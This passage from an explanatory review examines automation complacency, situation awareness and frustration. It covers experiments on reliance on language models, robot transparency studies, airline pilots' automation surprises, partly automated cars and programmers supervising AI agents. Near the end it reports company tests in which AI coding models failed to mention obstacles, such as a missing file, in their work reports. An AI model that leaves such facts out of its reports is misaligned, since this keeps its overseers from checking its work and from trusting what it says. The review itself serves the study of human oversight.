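One of the experiments tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to. Half of its 450 participants earned a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that they rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 per cent for the others. Many of those who followed the assistant blindly could therefore have caught its mistakes. The same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which helped.

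*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) helps to separate the two because it varied feedback and how sure people were of their own answers. The percentages below show how often a language model persuaded people to change their minds.

| | Unsure of their own answer | Confident in their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback showed that the model was consistently wrong | 61% | 21% |
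| No feedback | 89% | 44% |

These figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the main pattern is clear. With feedback, people relied more on the model when it was more reliable. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right four times in a row.

It is hard to call people complacent when they have no way to tell that the model is wrong. It is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the answer to follow a usually knowledgeable adviser. The 61 per cent is more troubling, because those people had seen the model fail repeatedly and still let it change their minds more often than chance would explain.

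People also seem to rely heavily on language models from the start. In one of the experiments, they followed the model 83 per cent of the time on the first trial. A model of mixed quality persuaded them more often than helpful human advisers did. Complacency with older automation develops over a period of good performance, about 20 minutes in the 1993 experiments, but people may already be complacent when they first use a language model.

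A model should be very frustrating to work with if its advice is wrong every time and a notice says so each time. People relied on it less as a result, which is again the opposite of what the claim predicts. The unsure people who kept following its advice may have given up on judging for themselves, but they may equally have had no better idea. The experimenters would have had to ask people how they felt about the model as the errors mounted to tell these explanations apart.

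The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels that they were told came from an AI system. They were less likely to fix wrong suggestions when fixing them took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. In the checking formula, extra work increases the effort of each check, so a sensible person would check somewhat less. The effect of attitudes is harder to justify, because liking AI doesn't make a particular suggestion more likely to be right.

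Few of these results show whether people tried to verify an answer before accepting it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory set-up that could show this. The researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers and also gave people a search engine. They logged what people did on screen and measured how much of the misinformation ended up in the finished work. Such a log can distinguish people who never searched from people who found the right answer but kept the model's version.

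## Experiments that vary how much the machine explains

If unexplained behaviour causes tunnel vision, lost situation awareness and complacency, people should fail less often when the machine explains itself. Researchers can test this fairly directly by giving people the same machine and task and varying how much the machine shows about what it is doing and why. In some of these experiments, a short reason stopped people from following bad advice, but longer explanations did not always help, and explanations seldom reduced frustration.

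### The SAT model

Much of this research uses the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues published in 2014. Agent transparency is how far a machine shows its goals, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The model sorts this information into three levels, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

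- **Level 1, goals and actions.** The machine shows its current state, what it is trying to do and how it plans to do it.
- **Level 2, reasoning.** The machine shows why it chose this action, including the limits it had to work within.
- **Level 3, projected outcomes.** The machine shows what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is.

A ground robot with a low battery might show that it is heading for base (level 1), that it needs its remaining charge to get there (level 2), and that it should arrive in four minutes, give or take one (level 3). The SAT model describes what a machine displays, but the person may not take all of it in, as with the Toulouse robot's battery warning.

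Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels don't depend on one another, so a machine could show a forecast without giving its reasons. But experimenters usually add the levels in order, which makes it hard to tell whether a benefit at level 3 comes from the forecast alone or from all three levels combined.

### Robots that show their reasons

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while following the robot on a small display. Each participant did the mission with four versions of the display, in varying order. The simplest showed level 1 information, such as the robot's goal and remaining resources. The second added the main motive for the robot's current action, the third also showed its predictions, and the fourth also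 showed its uncertainty.

People understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included predictions than when it gave the robot's motive without them. They also forecast the robot's next state better with predictions than with either simpler display. The gains were modest, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Also showing uncertainty did not improve scores further, and people's perception of the basic facts did not differ across the four displays.

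Some of this benefit is built into the test, since people can more easily say when a robot will arrive if its display gives an arrival time. Still, after an automation surprise, people lack this kind of information about what the machine will do next. Participants also trusted the robot most when it showed predictions, which is an improvement only if the robot deserved more trust. Their workload was the same with every display. The studies of this robot did not examine frustration.

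The same paper reports an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people classified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Showing them how accurate and uncertain the sensors were improved their classifications but also slowed their decisions and increased their workload. Mercado and colleagues found neither drawback when people worked with a planning agent.

A robot can also explain itself only when something happens, by sending a message or answering a question, instead of displaying its status constantly. In simulated searches of collapsed buildings, where a person watches the robot's camera feed and reports victims, teams tended to do better when the robot sent a moderate amount of information, including explanations, without being asked. People may have been freer to concentrate on the search as a result.

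Robot failures usually lower people's trust, even when the surroundings caused them, and an explanation that fits the situation can also raise that trust again. This is useful if the robot is reliable and the failure was bad luck. If the robot is likely to fail again, a convincing explanation could make people more complacent than no explanation would, so that they check the robot less than they should.

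### The RoboLeader experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the most detailed test of whether explanation prevents complacency. In each of its two experiments, 60 participants each led a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle through three half-hour missions. Six times in each mission, as the convoy neared a possible danger, a software agent called RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

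Two of the six recommendations were wrong. Participants could tell which ones, because a commander sent messages saying whether the danger was real or had cleared. But these messages were mixed in with others meant for different units, and participants also had to look for hostile targets in the camera images and answer questions about the situation.

In each experiment, Wright and colleagues randomly divided people into three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report.

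In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route only, and the researchers told people that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, it showed dangers on both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons listed each danger and whether RoboLeader had given it high, medium or low weight.

The researchers scored complacent behaviour from 0 to 6 by counting the wrong recommendations each person accepted over the three missions. This score measures automation bias, not how well people checked the recommendations. An eye tracker recorded pupil size and the number and length of fixations, but the researchers used these to estimate workload.

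| Average result | Recommendation only | With a reason | With a reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map of one route** | | | |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Frustration, out of 100 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| **Map of both routes** | | | |
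| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Trust in RoboLeader, from 12 to 84 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Frustration, out of 100 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 |

Among people who had the map of one route, those who saw no reason accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations, while those who saw a short reason accepted about a fifth. This difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Six of the eight people who accepted every wrong recommendation were in the group that saw no reasons. The reason probably helped by showing people what to check. Someone who reads that RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible bomb can look for the commander's message about that bomb.

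Adding the age of the report undid most of this gain. The researchers had included it to make people think harder about the quality of the information. They told people what the number meant but not how to use it, and they think this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to RoboLeader. The number may also have given people false confidence by making the recommendation look better informed, since people who saw it trusted RoboLeader more than those who saw only a reason.

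The group that saw the report's age accepted more bad advice, but it also felt less time pressure. It answered questions about its surroundings much better than the group that saw only a reason. Wright and colleagues suspect that these people were watching their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions, which would fit the attention theory of complacency.

### When the map already shows the reason

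When people had a map of both routes, giving reasons for the recommendations made no significant difference to how many wrong ones they accepted. Even people who were shown no reasons accepted only one in six. The map now showed most of the information in the reasons, so the reasons added less.

Wright (2016) compares the two experiments in *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*. The fuller map made people less complacent when RoboLeader gave no reason, or gave a reason and its age, but it made no difference when RoboLeader gave only a reason. A reason and a better view of the situation seem to partly substitute for each other. This comparison is weaker than those within each experiment because participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other.

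The fuller map also made people more doubtful of good advice. When they were shown no reason for the recommendations, they rejected nearly a third of the right ones, compared with about 7 per cent in the first experiment. Their total scores were between 13.2 and 13.4 out of 18, barely better than the 12 they would have got by accepting every recommendation. Counting only wrong acceptances would overstate how carefully these people supervised, because many of them were harder to persuade whether the advice was right or wrong.

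The evidence that showing a report's age encourages complacency is weaker here than in the first experiment. The group that saw the age accepted the most wrong recommendations, but the difference could easily be chance. Only four people in the experiment accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations, and most of them were in that group.

Wright and colleagues also use decision times to support their interpretation, reasoning that a quick decision shows little thought. But they count quick decisions as good performance too, which makes the measure hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the group with the best scores made its wrong acceptances fastest, in about 6 seconds compared with 8 for the others.

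Frustration and complacency didn't rise and fall together in either experiment. With the map of one route, adding a reason cut wrong acceptances by two thirds but left frustration the same. Adding the report's age as well lowered frustration by about 14 points, but wrong acceptances more than doubled, the opposite of what we would expect if frustration made people complacent. The drop in frustration is uncertain because it doesn't meet the stricter threshold the researchers set for comparing six workload ratings at once. With the map of both routes, frustration was almost the same in all three groups.

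### The source of a common statement

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, say that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nobody explains the aid's behaviour. They base this on a review of earlier work. Their own study developed a questionnaire about attitudes to monitoring, which 475 people completed online, and didn't vary explanations.

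The part about explanation cites only one source, a six-page conference paper by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*. As its title indicates, the paper concerns an aid that is more reliable in some circumstances than in others. Explaining such an aid means telling people when to watch it closely. That helps anyone dividing their attention between tasks, but it is different from explaining why a machine has just done something strange.

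The statement by Merritt and colleagues is also about reliable machines, which seldom puzzle or thwart their operators. It therefore gives some support to the idea that explanation reduces complacency, but none to the idea that complacency comes from frustration with odd behaviour. RoboLeader, which was wrong a third of the time, is the more relevant test, and giving a reason helped in one of its two experiments.

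### Introducing people to an AI teammate

People can also learn about a machine before they start work. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared ways of doing this in a study where 60 people played four rounds of a surveillance game. Each person flew one simulated aircraft and a rule-based AI agent flew another. The team had four minutes to identify targets and the weapons of the hostile ones. Identifying weapons required flying close enough to take damage.

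One group read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good at. Another group practised with the agent for a round. A control group learned only how to give it commands. In the game, people could let the agent choose its own priorities (the automatic mode), set the priorities themselves, or steer it directly.

Participants in all three groups mostly set the priorities themselves. The group that had practised used the automatic mode more than the others, especially in the first two rounds. Six people in the other two groups said they hesitated to use it because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment when the score counted. This is disuse of automation, not complacency. People who don't understand a machine may well avoid it if, as here, they have another way to do the job.

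The written document helped people quickly find a good strategy. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage than theirs, so they sent it to identify weapons while they stayed safe. But Bowers and colleagues think this group became too fixated on the strategy. Playing safe usually earned about 1,300 points, and people could earn much more only by taking some risks themselves and finishing early.

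This is fixation on a plan, and the researchers didn't track people's eyes, so it isn't evidence of tunnel vision in the usual sense. It isn't clearly perseveration either, because the plan still worked. Many people who took risks lost more points through damage than they gained by finishing early. The group that had read the document scored best in the last round, but over all four rounds the three groups' average scores were almost equal, at 1,275 to 1,295.

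Seven people showed something closer to tunnel vision. They gave the agent so many steering commands that they neglected their own aircraft, and they often took heavy damage. Bowers and colleagues don't know why they steered the agent so much. They may have distrusted it or simply liked being in control.

The groups had similar situation awareness when tested during pauses in the game, but the questions covered only where the two aircraft were and how much damage they had taken. Participants also took a separate three-question quiz on what the agent would do in particular situations. The two groups that had been introduced to the agent averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the control group 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

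The group that had practised with the agent reported significantly more frustration and effort than the others, although it knew the agent better than the control group did. People were also more frustrated when they took more damage and when they identified more of the weapons themselves. Their frustration seems to have come from playing a riskier game, not from confusion about the agent.

### Reviews of transparency

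The most relevant systematic review, by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues, is part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. It examines how transparency affects awareness, workload and performance in experiments on safety-critical work. When people supervise a machine or respond to its proposals, transparency tends to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload, although results vary with the task and the display.

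The dissertation also tested transparency in systems that steer ships away from collisions, and found effects on awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. In one experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret what such a system showed them. This test favours explanation because the navigators' task was to read the display, and an operator with a second task might never look at it.

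Later reviews and meta-analyses broadly agree that people use automation more accurately when it is more transparent, without taking longer to decide or reporting more workload. But averaging the results of different explanations can hide one that works poorly. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the two groups that saw reasons accepted an average of 1.9 wrong recommendations, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw none. A meta-analysis that compared "some explanation" with "none" would show a clear benefit, even though the fuller explanation was not reliably better than none.

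These reviews rarely cover frustration. Bhaskara, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, lists performance, response time, situation awareness, perceived usability and workload as the main outcomes. Even when a study finds no effect on total workload, people may have been less irritated.

### The effect on each failure

None of these transparency experiments measured tunnel vision properly. The nearest evidence comes from the second RoboLeader experiment, where people who got the longest messages spotted about 40 hostile targets on the cameras, compared with 48 for people who got reasons but weren't told how old the reasons were. The difference was borderline significant, but it suggests that a long explanation can draw attention away from other things. The best evidence that explanation helps with tunnel vision is still the Toulouse experiment, where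 the explanation replaced the camera picture, so operators could hardly miss it. An extra line of text at the side of the screen would probably not have worked.

Explanation helps situation awareness most when it tells people about the machine itself, as the supply robot's predictions did, and does less for awareness of everything else. In the RoboLeader experiments, reasons alone did not significantly improve people's answers to questions about their surroundings, what events meant for the convoy or what would happen next. The effect may depend on the person. In the second experiment, people with a good sense of spatial orientation understood the situation better when they saw reasons, while people with a poor one understood it worse. People have to fit the reasons together with the map, and some may not have enough spare mental capacity to do that.

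An explanation seems to reduce complacency when it gives people something specific to check that they couldn't easily have seen for themselves. It does little when the display already shows the same thing elsewhere. It can do harm when it adds detail people don't know how to use, because the machine then looks better informed but its mistakes are no easier to find. A designer could avoid some of this harm by saying what follows from each detail, for example that a report more than four hours old needs confirming.

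Frustration fell noticeably in only one of these comparisons, when RoboLeader gave the age of its reports, and people in that condition accepted more bad advice. It stayed the same when RoboLeader gave only a reason, and it was higher among people who had practised with their AI teammate. Patel and colleagues' earlier experiment also found no significant difference in frustration when a display showed more about what robots were doing. This may be because the machines in these experiments didn't block anyone's goal. A driver who can reject a detour with one click has little to be angry about, whether or not the machine gives a reason. An explanation might matter much more to an operator whose robot has just driven away from the target. The Toulouse researchers tested an explanation at that moment but did not ask their operators how frustrated they were.

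## Logs, interviews and surveys from systems in use

People in an experiment usually work with a machine for only an hour or two. Pilots, drivers, robot operators and programmers use theirs for months or years, so irritation and trust have time to grow. Researchers can follow them through surveys, interviews, cameras and software logs. Very little of this work measures frustration directly, but it does show how often machines confuse people and what people do about it.

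### Airline pilots

Modern airliners have a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route with little help. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a questionnaire about this system sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they didn't understand. Pilots who had flown another aircraft with a computerised cockpit were less likely to report surprises (42 per cent, against 72 per cent of the others), though there were only 19 of them.

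The pilots also reported problems they had experienced. The largest group, 63 reports, concerned the automatic control of climbs and descents, and 38 of these were about how the computer calculates and follows its path. Another 54 reports concerned the computer rejecting something a pilot had typed. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which didn't all accept the same format, and the "Invalid Entry" message didn't help. These rejections blocked what the pilots were trying to do, often under time pressure, and in some cases contributed to an aircraft breaking an altitude limit. A further 28 reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded.

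In one case, the aircraft stayed level after reaching the point where it should have started its descent. The crew eventually worked out that they hadn't updated the cruise altitude in the computer after a controller changed it. Meanwhile, the speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. The crew may have been so absorbed in working out the problem that they didn't watch the speed, but the published account doesn't record where they were looking.

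Other reports describe problems that don't look like complacency. Some pilots lost confidence in the flight director after it commanded steep or abrupt manoeuvres. In six reports, pilots could not get the aircraft out of the mode that guides it to the runway. One of those crews had to turn suddenly for an air traffic controller, tried two other modes, and then ended the authority conflict by turning off all the automatic flight systems.

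Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those with a good story to tell were probably more likely to reply. The answers also don't show how often surprises happen. To find out, de Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and estimated about three surprises per pilot per year. The typical pilot in the sample flew 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than one in ten surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one damaged it. Surprises were more common among pilots with less experience, in more complex flight modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

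De Boer and Sidney Dekker, the critic of "folk models", then used the same answers to test Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency. In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), they compare it with a rival account in which people fit what they see into their existing picture of the situation until the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. They conclude that the rival fits better, for three reasons, each of which is weaker than it looks:

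- **Trust.** Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said it had not changed their trust in the automation. De Boer and Dekker argue that on Parasuraman and Manzey's account even one failure should reduce trust considerably. But a pilot with thousands of hours may have learned long ago how far to trust it, so one more surprise tells them little.
- **Discovery.** Some 89 per cent said they had noticed the surprise themselves, without an alert or a colleague. A survey can only count the surprises that somebody noticed, however, and a complacent pilot may never notice.
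- **Causes.** Pilots could tick several causes. Most blamed a system malfunction, which de Boer and Dekker interpret as a sign that pilots didn't understand the system, since real malfunctions are rare. They put complacency or too much trust at 12 per cent. That is 38 of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and as a share of the 180 events it is 21 per cent. Lost situation awareness rises from 8 to 14 per cent in the same way.

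About one pilot in five blamed their latest surprise at least partly on complacency, which people do not readily see in themselves or admit to. The survey did not list frustration as a possible cause and had no question about it as an effect.

Pilots can sometimes explain an automation surprise. One Dutch pilot reported that an aircraft had turned back towards an earlier point on its route, which was surprising for a fraction of a second even though the reason was clear. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested how often pilots can explain such events. They gave airline pilots written descriptions of a properly working system doing something unexpected and asked for every possible cause. They had usable answers from 178 pilots, each of whom saw three of the five events.

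| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing when the pilot set a lower altitude | 49% |
| Ignored a command to turn just after take-off | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly chosen runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 21% |

The first event is easy to understand because a pilot flying by hand could also miss the radio beam. In the last two, the computer makes calculations that pilots can't see. Pilots with more flying hours did no better, although experience seems to reduce surprise. Perhaps pilots learn to expect what the computer does without learning why it does it. If so, they work for years without understanding much of the automation's behaviour.

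A change of runway is therefore a good moment to check which mode the automation is in. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, asked 276 US airline pilots how often they deliberately check the mode after a change that makes them reprogram the computer. Of these, 54 per cent said at least 86 per cent of the time, but about a fifth said 60 per cent of the time or less. Bhana treats such lapses as complacency. The true rate of checking may be lower, because people tend to overstate their good habits, or higher, because some pilots may look at the mode so routinely that they don't count it as a deliberate check.

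In another set of survey answers from the Flight Safety Foundation, a third of 105 responses listed the loss of hand-flying skill as a significant problem. One pilot wrote that most pilots "have relaxed too much" to catch up easily when the automation goes wrong. This comment describes being out of the loop and suggests that comfort is the cause.

### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many cars can now steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver still has to watch the road. Researchers use cameras in these cars to record ordinary journeys, which avoids the artificial calm of a simulator.

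*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compared where drivers looked before and after they took over from the car. With Autopilot on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving. Some of this difference may not be due to the automation, because drivers often take over in response to a junction or another car, which would bring their eyes back to the road anyway.

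A month-long trial gives a better idea of how inattention develops. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. Half of them had a Volvo that could steer as well as control its speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without the system. Ten drivers are too few for a precise figure, but they knew cameras were recording them, which should have made them more careful. Inattention grew as they got used to the system, as it may have for the operator in the Tempe crash. The trial didn't depend on the car doing anything puzzling.

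Some cars brake for no reason the driver can see, which drivers call phantom braking. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation covering about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months. Owners reported sudden braking without warning, sometimes several times in one journey. These complaints are a clear example, from outside the laboratory, of unexplained machine behaviour that bothered people enough to report it.

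But 354 complaints is fewer than one for every thousand cars. Owners who weren't bothered by the braking had no reason to complain, and neither did those who quietly stopped using the system, so the complaints overrepresent people who were upset and kept using it. They also provide little evidence about attention, because hard braking on an open road is difficult to miss and the complaints don't record whether drivers watched the car more closely on the next journey. Camera recordings from before and after phantom braking could show whether they did, and whether they switched the automation off, as angry taxi drivers tended to do in the simulator.

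### Robot operators

Expert operators of remote robots can describe puzzling behaviour in more detail than most drivers can. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) covers 16 practice search-and-rescue missions in which robots looked for objects such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. Four were hour-long runs in caves, and the other 12 were half-hour runs on an outdoor course in Brisbane, usually with three robots. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, took turns at the outdoor missions and were interviewed after each one. In half of these missions they could take control at any time, and in the rest they could only confirm the objects that the robots found.

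The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the operator could step in and 81 when they could not. After the hands-off missions, the operators trusted the robots more but still couldn't always tell what a robot was trying to do. In one mission, a robot squeezed past an obstacle and then stopped exploring because it had not generated a new task for itself.

One operator distinguished frustration from stress without being asked to. He found the hands-off mission less stressful, because he couldn't make a bad decision, but more frustrating, because he wanted to jump in and help but wasn't allowed to. He seems to have known what the robots were doing wrong. On another day, trouble with the robots put him in a worse mood and he felt the urge to intervene more often, though he thought the harder course might also have been a reason. An irritated operator who keeps taking over isn't complacent, though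 he may get in the robots' way.

When the operators could take control, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at an object after a robot had detected it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds in the hands-off missions. One explained that someone holding the joystick can't do anything else. But each operator did the hands-off mission second, on the same course with the objects in the same places, so they may have been faster because they already knew what to expect. In one hands-off mission, an operator sent some reports late because "robots doing cool things" distracted him.

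Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, held 90-minute interviews with 16 people who regularly work with robots. The interviewees used robots to search disaster sites, pick apples, inspect mines, make aircraft parts and assist in practice surgery. Fourteen worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their machines better than most users do.

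Eleven people described acting too late, and some of them blamed tunnel vision, saying they had focused on one robot or one panel of the screen. A drone operator was late to notice a low-battery warning because he was looking elsewhere. This was much like what happened to the operators in the Toulouse experiment, except that here the drone had not behaved oddly. Eight people described being confused by a robot or its messages. One apple-picking arm took a strange path because its software chose at random among eight possible solutions. In a factory, someone thought a robot had broken down when it was only planning its next move, and disrupted the work by stepping in.

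These accounts suggest that puzzling behaviour can lead to tunnel vision without frustration. According to the interviews, people who don't trust a robot tend to "babysit" it and lose track of the other robots and the mission as a whole. Distrust would then cause the narrowing of attention that the claim attributes to emotion. One person who had worked with a simulated robot that could change its own level of autonomy described a "fight for control", with the two switching back and forth whenever they disagreed.

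Seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned frustration or stress. Senaratne and colleagues list these among the consequences of poor awareness, whereas the claim treats them as a cause. The interviews could hardly have shown frustration to be a cause, because the interviewer first explained Endsley's model of situation awareness, then asked about failures caused by gaps in awareness, and never asked whether frustration had caused such a gap.

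The operators had also developed defences against tunnel vision. Ten of them regularly scanned the whole display, and some kept rough track of how long it had been since they last looked at each robot. This takes effort and experience, so an experiment that tests beginners for a few minutes may exaggerate how easily professionals develop tunnel vision, although the accident reports show that they do.

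### People supervising AI agents

Programmers were among the first people to share their daily work with AI agents, language models that carry out a task in many steps by reading files, running commands and changing code. In Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey*, the most common frustration with AI tools was answers that are almost right but not quite, chosen by 66 per cent of those who answered the question. People often understand these errors well once they have found them. The time it takes to debug AI-written code was chosen by 45 per cent. More respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI output (46 per cent) than trusted it (33 per cent). The survey did not measure how strongly people felt about these problems or what they did next.

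When someone passes on AI-generated work without checking it, the frustration may fall on a colleague. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites a survey in which 38 per cent of US desk workers said they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that someone else has to put right. They estimated that dealing with it took 3.4 hours a month. Because the complacent person and the frustrated one may be different people, finding high levels of both complacency and frustration in the same office doesn't show that either causes the other.

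Logs show what people do, regardless of how they feel. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, its programming agent. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it act without asking. New users let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

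The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users have stopped inspecting each step and now watch for signs of trouble, which may be a better use of their time. Counting only approvals would make it seem that experience makes people complacent. But the people with 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it. Users whom it confused or angered may have left after ten sessions, so the logs of long-term users are poor evidence of the effects of frustration.

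*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share later reverted did not rise. This is some evidence against harmful complacency, because if reviewers had approved the extra code with little checking, and the code was no better than before, a larger share should have been reverted.

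This is not conclusive, however. If a firm makes twice as many changes and reverts the same share, it still reverts twice as many changes. A firm also reverts a change only when somebody finds the fault and thinks undoing the change is the best remedy. Careless reviewing would let more faults through, but more of them could also go undiscovered, or developers could fix them with a further change that doesn't count as a reversion. Reversions therefore reflect only the faults people discovered, and they don't measure how carefully people checked.

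An agent can make its work harder to check by leaving things out of its report. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that in two of its tests these models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. These results come from a company's tests, not from customers' projects, but they bear on how tunnel vision, lost situation awareness and complacency might arise in practice. A person who reads a report that doesn't mention the missing file has nothing to be puzzled or frustrated by, and little reason to look further. If the omission came to light later, the frustration would probably make that person check the next report more carefully.

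The pilots' self-reported checks, the drivers' hand positions and the programmers' approvals don't show whether people who check less are complacent or are right to trust the machine. To find out, we need to know how many faults there were to find. A firm could plant harmless faults in a small sample of its agents' code changes, count how many its reviewers catch, and ask the reviewers the same day how frustrated they had been.
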